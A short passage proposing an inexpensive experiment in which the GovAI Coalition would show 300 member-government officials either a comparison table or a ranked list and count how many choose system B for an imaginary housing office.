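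An inexpensive experiment could compare this table with an ordinary ranked list. The GovAI Coalition could ask 300 officials from its member governments to choose a system for the same imaginary housing office, showing half of them the table and half the list. It could then count how many officials in each group chose B, the right answer under the published floors.
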